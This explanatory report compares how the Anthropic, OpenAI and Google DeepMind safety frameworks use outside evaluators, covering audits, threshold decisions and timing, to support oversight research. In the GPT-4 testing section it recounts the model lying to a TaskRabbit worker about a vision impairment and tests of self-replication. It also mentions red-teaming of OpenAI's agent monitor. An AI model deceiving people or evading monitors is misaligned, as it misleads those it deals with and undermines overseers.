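# Roles assigned to external evaluators in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

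## The three frameworks and what outside evaluators can be asked to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the developers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, have each published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in the company's models to tests, safeguards and decisions about development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind refers to "severe risks" and Anthropic to "catastrophic risks". Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework", although California now requires large developers to publish a document of this kind.

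The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and other developers have since taken it up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and some form of accountability in all twelve. Readers can learn little about outside evaluation from the last figure, because METR also counts internal oversight and public disclosure as accountability. The passages it quotes from the South Korean company Naver, for example, describe only Naver's own committees and board. To learn what a company has promised outsiders, one has to read the wording of its framework.

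### From test to deployment

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or further steps. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying the model. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then also protect against the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

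People inside the company judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that view the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. By 1 September it had run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it designated Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Test scores alone do not settle such a finding, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment" based also on factors such as how sound the tests were.

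An industry body of AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes the usual process as two assessments in a row. The developer asks whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI fills in the steps as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests before deployment and compile the results into a Capabilities Report.
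2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.
3. For a model that has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways in which the harm could come about, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains.
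4. SAG recommends deployment, requests more evaluation of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, under the oversight of a board committee.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's main document has been the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, so Anthropic can release a model without first writing a Risk Report for it. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate governance body. Both bodies must approve the report if the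 case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Neither company gives a vote to external evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or assess its evidence. Evaluators contribute findings and criticism, and executives decide how to respond. What an evaluator can change therefore depends on which job the company assigns it and when.

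### Four jobs for an outsider

The most familiar job for outside evaluators is to find out what a model can do. In external testing, they run their own tests on a model or its safeguards. METR, for instance, independently evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic deployed it, and published a summary on 22 September 2026. The value of such work comes largely from using different methods from the company's. A company that builds its tests around one way a model might help an attacker may miss another, and an outsider who repeats those tests will probably miss it too.

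A model capable of serious harm may still be fit for release if it refuses dangerous requests, if monitoring catches misuse, or if only trusted people can use it. These safeguards need a different kind of test, in which an evaluator tries to defeat them. In work METR published on 22 October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities that a capability test of the same agents would not have revealed.

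External review starts from the developer's written evidence and reasoning. METR, for example, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A reviewer asks whether the tests measure what the company thinks they measure, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test on which high marks might show an ability to help build a weapon, or only a good general knowledge of microbes. A flaw in how staff ran a test may come to light only when someone runs it again, so some reviewers repeat a few of the developer's tests to check the reported figures. This still counts as review because the aim is to check the developer's case.

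The remaining job is the compliance check, in which an outsider establishes whether the company followed its own rules. Anthropic commits to commissioning one roughly every year, on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is. A checker might look for lapses like those Anthropic found when it reviewed its own first year under the policy, which its policy page still carries in a list dated October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

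Companies also bring in outsiders to help with their own work. A developer without biologists, for example, may hire some to design a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. On its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to "help inform and guide the approach". That wording is loose enough to cover any of these arrangements, from a hired biologist to a full independent evaluation.

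### What a clause commits the company to

Six questions bring out the force of a clause on outside evaluation:

- Is it required, conditional or discretionary?
- If there is a condition, who decides that it holds?
- Does the outsider's work come before or after the finding that a model has crossed a threshold?
- Does it come before or after the decision to deploy?
- What access does the outsider get?
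- Who may publish the results?

A required provision is one that the company must carry out. It must carry out a conditional provision if a stated condition holds, and it may carry out a discretionary one if it chooses. Three invented clauses show the difference:

- "Before we deploy a new frontier model, we will have an external evaluator test it for dangerous capabilities."
- "Before we deploy a new frontier model, we will have an external evaluator test it for dangerous capabilities, if we judge such testing warranted."
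- "Before we deploy a new frontier model, we may have an external evaluator test it for dangerous capabilities."

Suppose the company wants to release a model in two weeks and the only qualified evaluator needs six. The plain "will" makes the provision a requirement, so the company has to delay the release or break its word. But the clause would still allow it to look for a less qualified evaluator who works faster, offer that evaluator two days with the public version of the model, ignore the findings and publish nothing.

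A provision that requires outside testing "if we judge such testing warranted" is conditional. The company can release on time without outside testing if it honestly thinks its own tests are enough, but it cannot conclude that outside testing is warranted and then skip it to keep the date. If it did, a memo recording that conclusion would prove a breach. If the provision instead said the company "may" use outside testing, the same memo would not prove a breach, because the company never promised to act on its own judgment. This difference is hard to see from outside, where nobody has the memo. A condition that outsiders can check for themselves, such as a score on a public test, would bind the company more tightly. OpenAI's 2025 provisions on outside testing open with "If we deem", so they depend on the company's own judgment.

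A company that says it will "aim to" or "work toward" something commits only to trying, so it can fall short in any given case without breaking its promise. "Usually" also allows exceptions. Anthropic says it "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" on a draft Risk Report, which lets it decide whether to do so for any particular report.

An outside test is often informative only if the evaluator has enough access. When OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities itself, it uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. An evaluator who has only the public version may measure the model's refusals instead of its capabilities. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a redacted report may be missing the most important evidence. And if the company can veto publication, readers cannot tell whether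 an evaluator's silence means there was nothing to report.

### Why timing matters

A company whose own tests miss a dangerous capability may wrongly conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. It would then write no Safeguards Report and release the model with ordinary protections. If its framework involves external evaluators only after the company finds that a model has crossed the threshold, none would examine this one. An external capability test before the company reached its conclusion might catch the error. A safeguards review could not, because it covers only whether the protections are sufficient for a model already found to have crossed the threshold.

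These findings can be close calls. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An independent test or second opinion is most useful when the result is this uncertain. Once a company treats its model as having crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, another capability test is less useful than having outsiders try to break the safeguards.

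Outside evaluations also differ in whether their findings arrive before or after the deployment decision. Earlier findings can delay a release or change its terms. Later findings can still lead the company to add protections or withdraw the model, and they may shape its next decision, but by then people are already using the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that reviewing test methods helps most while the developer can still change the tests. Evaluation before deployment is not always early enough. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before any public release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now apply their frameworks to some systems that only their own staff use.

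### Versions of the frameworks

The companies have revised their frameworks at very different rates. The dates below are effective dates for Anthropic and the dates on the documents for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

- Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy: 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026).
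- OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: Beta (18 December 2023), version 2 (15 April 2025).
- Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026).

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's current version is the oldest of the three. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was working on a new one. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.

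## The first frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024

In early 2023, before any of the frameworks existed, an outside team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities. The team, ARC Evals, was part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. It wanted to know whether a model could keep running and spread without human help by getting money, renting servers and setting up copies of itself.

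### The ARC Evals tests

GPT-4 could only produce text, so ARC built a simple program around it that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists some of the tasks, including a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one test, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

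That result is weak evidence about the version of GPT-4 released to the public. ARC had access to several early versions but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of a task. A model may fail a task only because it keeps making one mistake that a little training would fix, or because its developer has trained it to refuse.

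In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, team leader Beth Barnes described how her team tried to compensate. She said that staff sometimes had the model produce several options and picked the most promising. At other times they corrected a specific kind of error by hand, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model could manage the rest. One person acted as the model's web browser and followed commands like "click on this". These were reasonable guesses at what a better-equipped model could do, but Barnes called some of them "hacks". OpenAI wrote that a "reliable judgement" of the model's risky capabilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released the model without waiting for either.

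Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by May 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and called the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations". One reason was poor access. METR had also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform deployment decisions. So even with full access and a perfect test, METR could not have warned the public, and the companies could have ignored the result.

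Barnes had in mind a more demanding arrangement, in which an auditor would receive the model in its basic form, with a budget for adding tools and improving its performance. A company would have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before deploying one, because use by staff or early customers could be almost as risky as a full release. The first frameworks adopted the idea of testing during development but assigned the work to the companies' own staff.

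### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are not likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised stronger security before training such a model and stronger safeguards before deploying it.

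The policy mentions outsiders often, mostly as advisers. ARC Evals advised on the policy as a whole and on the tests of autonomy, and when Anthropic announced the policy it called ARC Evals' expertise "instrumental" to the design of its evaluation procedures. Biosecurity experts would help Anthropic decide which biological threats to worry about and how to test for them. Anthropic chose its security measures in consultation with researchers whose report was forthcoming from the research organisation RAND. None of these advisers was responsible for judging whether a finished model had crossed a threshold. The policy also includes "partner safety evaluation", which refers to Anthropic's checks on the companies that distribute its models rather than to outside evaluation of the models themselves.

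Anthropic's security commitments for ASL-2, which applied immediately, included "mandatory external reviews" and validation such as SOC 2, a type of report in which outside auditors assess how a company protects its systems and data. Such reviews can show how hard it would be to steal Claude, but they don't assess its capabilities.

The requirement for expert red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, began at ASL-3. Before Anthropic deployed an ASL-3 model, "world-class experts" would try to get dangerous help from it with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic, and the topics had to include cyberattacks and extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the experts obtained information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse, Anthropic could not deploy the model. The red-teamers'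 results therefore had more force than ARC's had with GPT-4. But Anthropic did not require the experts to come from outside, so a company could have met the standard with its own specialists if it had the right ones on staff.

Anthropic mentioned outside audits of its safety measures only at ASL-4, the level for models that might, for example, become the main source of national security risk in some field. It wrote that "verifiability of the above measures should be supported by external audits", referring to security, research showing that the model would not undermine its developer's control, capability evaluations and automated detection of harmful use. Anthropic's reason was that a company running such a model could harm everyone else. This is the broadest role for outsiders in any of the three early frameworks, but it appears in what Anthropic called a "possible sketch" of a level it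 had not yet defined.

The red-teaming provision applied only if Anthropic wanted to deploy an ASL-3 model, and it had no such model in September 2023. The sentence on external audits did not require audits under any condition. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, but it could leave audits out when it did so.

Anthropic's own staff would determine whether a model had reached ASL-3. They would run tests at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, had grown fourfold. For autonomy, the policy gives five placeholder tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately insecure server and adding a feature to open-source software. The model would get ten attempts at each task and need to succeed only once to pass it. A model that passed at least half the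 tasks, meaning three of the five, would no longer stay at ASL-2. Anthropic would fine-tune the model for these tests, train it not to refuse, and spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt. This would give its staff much of the access that ARC had lacked with GPT-4.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model reached the level of real concern, so it aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the test threshold and that level. This was wider than the fourfold gap between tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that staff had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the policy's ambiguous wording arguably required an update. Anthropic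 may well have been right to judge that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing tests it had run and gaps it had found itself.

The stated aim of the procedural commitments in Anthropic's policy was "verifiable compliance". The Responsible Scaling Officer would report on implementation each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both would also receive the test results promptly, and Anthropic would publish them after deployment "where possible".

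### OpenAI's audit clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later and contained the firmest early promise of an outside check. OpenAI would keep a Scorecard rating its models Low, Medium, High or Critical, both with and without safeguards, in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its ratings with safeguards were Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were High or lower.

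Under the heading "Accountability", OpenAI wrote that Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The stated purpose was "accurate reporting of results", which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe to release. Auditors could work "either by reproducing findings or by reviewing methodology to ensure soundness", and OpenAI required only one of the two. Repeating a test can expose careless work or a misreported score, while reviewing the methodology can show that the test measured the wrong thing.

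The promise covered low ratings as well as high ones, so an auditor could in principle have examined a model that OpenAI had rated Medium and found that it should have been rated High. Neither of the other two early frameworks assigned that task to an outsider.

The timing was much looser. Audits would take place "at a cadence specified by the SAG", or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one. Leadership appointed SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and had the final say on audits unless the board overruled it. The executives whose decisions depended on the ratings therefore also controlled how often outsiders checked those ratings. The same document set a monthly schedule for risk reports, which SAG's chair, leadership or the board could change, and recommended safety drills at least once a year, but it set no minimum frequency for audits.

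The words "will be audited" make the provision a requirement, but it is hard to say what would have violated it. An audit every two years would have satisfied the wording, and a first audit three years after publication might have too. OpenAI also did not make an audit a condition of deployment. Deployment depended on the rating, and a Medium rating was enough even if no outsider had seen it.

OpenAI's two worked examples suggest that it intended something stricter for dangerous models. In one, staff find that a new model is High for persuasion. They add safeguards that bring it down to Medium, and a "requested third-party audit" confirms this before OpenAI approves deployment. In the other, staff forecast that a model still in training will become Critical for cybersecurity within six months, and an audit confirms that the safeguards are sufficient before development continues to that point.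 Both audits come before the decision, but the examples are illustrations, and both concern models that OpenAI has already identified as dangerous. Both also include the caveat "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI did not explain what it would do if none could.

In a separate sentence, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". This would have allowed more outside testing, but OpenAI did not specify any tests, type of access or dates. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* called the audit clause the only relevant commitment on outside evaluation and asked for a stronger one.

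It is unclear whether any audit under the clause took place. OpenAI's Preparedness team was to coordinate third-party auditing with another team called Trustworthy AI. In a later account of its outside testing, OpenAI wrote that it had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before deployment ever since GPT-4. In such evaluations, outside teams use their own methods to test what a model can do, whereas an auditor under the 2023 clause would have checked OpenAI's own evaluations. These tests therefore do not show that OpenAI kept its promise. A lack of published audits would not show that OpenAI broke it either, because the company promised to keep audit records visible to its board and within the company, but did not promise to publish them.

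The clause lasted sixteen months, until OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it in April 2025. Under the replacement, the company arranges outside testing when it judges that such testing is warranted.

### Google DeepMind's first framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It set Critical Capability Levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company would use "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels, and would then draw up a response plan. It aimed to run the evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

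Google DeepMind's framework listed four core components of its general approach. The last was to involve external parties "where appropriate", which left the company to decide when to involve them. Google DeepMind still uses similarly loose wording. Outsiders had no role in the framework's steps for testing models and responding to the results.

The only other passage about outside assessment is under "Future work", where Google DeepMind wrote that it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and reducing risk. The company could fulfill this commitment by considering third-party involvement and deciding against it. Google DeepMind was also considering whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met an evaluation threshold. These bodies would hear about the result after the company had reached it, and the company would have no reason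 to contact them if the model did not meet the threshold.

Google DeepMind's framework also included red-teaming, in a safeguard standard listed for some dangerous models. Under that standard, a red team would have to show before deployment that the protections were strong enough. The framework did not specify that the team should be independent, and it described all its deployment measures as illustrative. The public announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), did not list external involvement among the framework's three key components, which were identifying dangerous capabilities, testing for them and applying protections.

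METR's early survey of company frameworks described them as including "intentions to explore accountability mechanisms", such as oversight by third parties or boards. That is a fair description of Google DeepMind's text, but OpenAI had promised more. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025.

### Deciding that a model is below a threshold

Under all three frameworks, a company could conclude that a model was below a threshold without involving outsiders. Suppose a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, but the company's tests missed this because staff did not draw out its full ability. Anthropic would have kept the model at ASL-2, where the expert red-teaming did not apply. Google DeepMind would have seen no early warning and had no reason to write a response plan. OpenAI would have rated the model Medium or lower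 and could have released it. Only OpenAI had promised an outside check that might later have found the mistake, but the model could have been in public use for months by then.

The companies could also set aside a warning from their tests without outside help. If a model passed Anthropic's tests for ASL-3 warning signs and the necessary security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the result. It could then decide that the tests had been "overly conservative", write new ones and carry on. Google DeepMind similarly allowed itself to respond to an early warning with "more precise" evaluations. Such provisions are reasonable because tests designed to give early warnings will produce false alarms, but a company with an expensive training run on hold has a strong incentive to conclude that a warning is false. Anthropic had the better safeguard, because it had to revise its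 policy before it resumed training, with its board's approval and after consulting the LTBT. The revision would appear in the public document, so outsiders would at least have learned that the test had changed.

The companies' caution about promising more is defensible. Google DeepMind believed that the models of 2024 could not yet pose the risks it was planning for, and Anthropic thought much the same of Claude 2. Qualified evaluators were also scarce. METR, the most obvious candidate, said its priority was developing the science of evaluation, and it was unsure how far it could expand into testing for companies without neglecting that work. If the frameworks had strictly required outside testing of every model, a company might have had to wait because no qualified evaluator was available.

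The GPT-4 tests weaken this defence, because they showed that an outside team could do useful work before a release even with poor access. Anthropic relied on such work in its first policy, which cited two earlier evaluations, one of which Anthropic had carried out with ARC, as showing that a model similar to Claude 2 was "strictly below ASL-3". An outside evaluator had therefore contributed to Anthropic's first published finding that a model was below a threshold, but the policy did not require one for the next finding. METR thought it important that evaluators have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, but it still had neither when it clarified its role in 2024.

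## Anthropic's second policy: outside experts and the new reports, October 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's second policy, version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024 and gave outsiders more to do. The company promised to consult external experts while assessing its models, and to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than usual. It also promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still made the decisions.

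Anthropic also changed what its staff had to prove. Under version 1.0, a model moved up to ASL-3 if it passed certain tests that Anthropic had written in advance. In version 2.0, "ASL" referred to sets of safeguards. To keep a model under the basic set, the ASL-2 Standard, staff had to show that it was well short of two capability thresholds. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was the ability to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. If staff could not show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. An outside tester could therefore affect the result by raising serious doubts, without proving that the model was dangerous.

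### The steps from first check to decision

Version 2.0 sets out this sequence:

1. In a preliminary assessment, staff compare the model with the last one that went through full testing. They go on to a full assessment if effective compute has grown fourfold, if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have built up, or if the RSO asks for one. Otherwise they stop. Outsiders have no role.
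2. In the full assessment, staff map the ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, test it without its safety training, and forecast how much better it might do by the next round. Outsiders enter here, because Anthropic commits to consulting external experts.
3. Staff write a Capability Report, which presents the results, argues that the threshold is far enough away and makes recommendations about deployment. Other internal teams comment on it.
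4. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the case holds. They may consult external experts first.
5. If they decide to deploy, they send their decision, the report, the internal comments and "any external feedback" to the board and the LTBT before going ahead. Neither body has to approve.
6. If the case fails, staff bring the safeguards up to the ASL-3 Standard and check that the model does not need something stronger still. They write a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections are sufficient, and it goes through the same comments, decision and notice. External experts again contribute to the assessment, and may contribute before the decision.

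The LTBT receives the reports as part of Anthropic's governance and has no duty to test the models or assess the evidence, although Anthropic calls it "an external body" in its glossary.

Anthropic also rewrote its commitment to expert red-teaming, which now has to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic deliberately did not specify the number of hours, the testers' access or the pass mark, and it still did not require the red-teamers to come from outside the company.

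### Outside input before and after a decision

The main clause on expert input requires Anthropic to consult outside experts during its assessments but makes consulting them before final decisions optional. Under the clause, Anthropic "will solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" while it develops and conducts its assessments, and it "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions".

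The requirement is easy to meet because Anthropic did not set a minimum for the number of experts, their time or their access. If a virologist helps design a test, staff run it, and executives then decide that the model is below the threshold, Anthropic meets the requirement even if the virologist never learns the score. "Input" could also mean weeks of testing with an unrestricted model.

Under the policy, Anthropic will also "in general" seek internal and external feedback on each finished report and on the executives' conclusions, "to inform future refinements to our methodology". Because this feedback is meant to improve the next assessment, it can arrive after people have started using the model. For "high-stakes issues", the executives "will likely" seek feedback before deciding. This wording does not commit them to doing so, and Anthropic decides which issues are high-stakes.

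Anthropic committed more firmly to internal criticism, which it said it would seek "for each" report. Employees can be good critics, partly because they can see material the company would not show an outsider. But they also work for the executives whose decision their criticism could affect.

The policy gives outside test results somewhat more weight than outside opinions. To clear a model, staff should incorporate findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "when available". This means staff cannot leave out an unwelcome result they already have, but Anthropic does not have to arrange an evaluation. Anthropic also aims to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, so a slower evaluator's results might arrive after the decision.

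Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing the danger, which "will involve engaging with experts in cyber operations". It could do this testing before or after deployment. Anthropic must notify the US government after Anthropic itself finds that a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, but the notice gives the government no power over the release.

### Checks on procedure and security

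The yearly compliance review is the only provision in version 2.0 that requires a third party to check Anthropic's conduct under the policy as a whole. Under this provision, Anthropic "will commission" a review of whether it "adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". Anthropic expected to adjust the list of commitments over time because nobody had done such a review before.

A reviewer could determine whether staff ran a full assessment when one was due, whether they consulted any external experts, and whether the board received the Capability Report before deployment. The reviewer would not judge whether the tests were good, whether the model was below the threshold, or whether the safeguards would stop an attacker. The reviewer also could not find a breach if the executives consulted nobody outside the company before a close decision.

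Anthropic did not specify who would qualify as a reviewer, what records the reviewer would see or whether the findings would be published. As of May 2026, its policy page described the company's own review of its first year with a safety policy, but no third-party review. Version 2.0 and its two minor revisions were in force for sixteen months, long enough for at least one third-party review to fall due. One may have taken place without being published.

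Anthropic included separate checks in the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company must "develop plans" to audit its security programme and report the findings to management. It expects but does not require the plans to include independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. Because these checks concern theft, an auditor could approve the company's security without learning anything about what the model can do.

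### The dispute over audits

In May 2024, while still revising the policy, Anthropic had set itself a broader aim, writing that its safety and security measures should be "validated publicly or by disinterested experts". A reader asked whether validation meant confirming that the measures were sufficient or only that staff had carried them out well. An Anthropic employee replied that the natural reading was some combination of the two, but that sufficiency was very hard to validate. In version 2.0, the chief executive and the RSO judge sufficiency, and the third-party review covers procedure.

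In an online discussion after version 2.0 appeared, a critic asked for strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee called this a "fabricated option" for the time being because no third party could yet perform such an audit, and cited METR's statement that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. The employee also noted that Anthropic had promised to seek expert feedback on its reports and was funding new evaluators.

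The critic took METR's statement as evidence of problems with access and secrecy that Anthropic could help fix. Anthropic could promise to share models with METR before deployment, give it better access and let it publish. The critic added that auditors could examine security as well as capabilities.

A METR staff member then partly agreed with both. METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. It also did not want to discourage competitors, or give the false impression that it oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm if something were badly wrong. Even so, the staff member thought companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for lighter work. Such work included commenting on a test plan, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing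 a METR employee inside a company to observe. If METR was too busy for an evaluation under a formal arrangement, it would expect to say publicly that the company had done its part.

The Anthropic employee's point about full audits was reasonable, because no organisation had shown that it could examine a company's models, tests and safeguards and give a reliable verdict on the whole. But METR's answer shows that this was a poor reason to rule out smaller commitments. For example, Anthropic could have promised to give every Capability Report to an outside reviewer before the decision, if a qualified reviewer was available. It had already promised to commission a kind of compliance review that nobody had tried, so a lack of precedent did not have to prevent a commitment.

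### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without changing the outsiders' roles. In version 2.1, effective 31 March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In version 2.2, effective 14 May, it narrowed the range of insiders whom the ASL-3 Security Standard had to guard against. Version 2.2 kept the wording of version 2.0 in its provisions on expert input, government notice and the compliance review.

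The change on insiders still affected what an outside security auditor would look for. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text also excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from many people defeating a model's safeguards than from one employee stealing the model. That may be right, but an auditor could now find the company compliant without checking whether it could stop such an employee. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the LTBT, and Anthropic did not have to consult any external evaluator.

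Version 2.2 remained in force until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the Capability and Safeguards Reports with the Risk Report.

### Outside tests of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 Standard, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it kept under ASL-2. Anthropic used outsiders much more than its policy required.

The main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes three days of testing by staff from the consulting firm Deloitte who had extensive experience in biosecurity. They tested both the ordinary models and versions without safety training. Deloitte reported on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. For Opus 4, the testers noted substantially greater risk at some steps towards acquiring a biological weapon.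 For Sonnet 4, they noted some improvement but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

Deloitte also graded a trial in which participants from outside Anthropic had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people used either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold improvement, which Anthropic judged too close to the 2.8-fold threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was sensible, because the trial was small and the Opus 4 score had a margin of 13 percentage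 points either way.

Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the company Signature Science helped Anthropic write two other tests, both long virology tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of them, above the 80% mark that Anthropic had set as a positive sign of ASL-3 capability. Anthropic still said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. But it shows that helping to design a test gives outside organisations only limited influence, since Anthropic still decided what the score meant.

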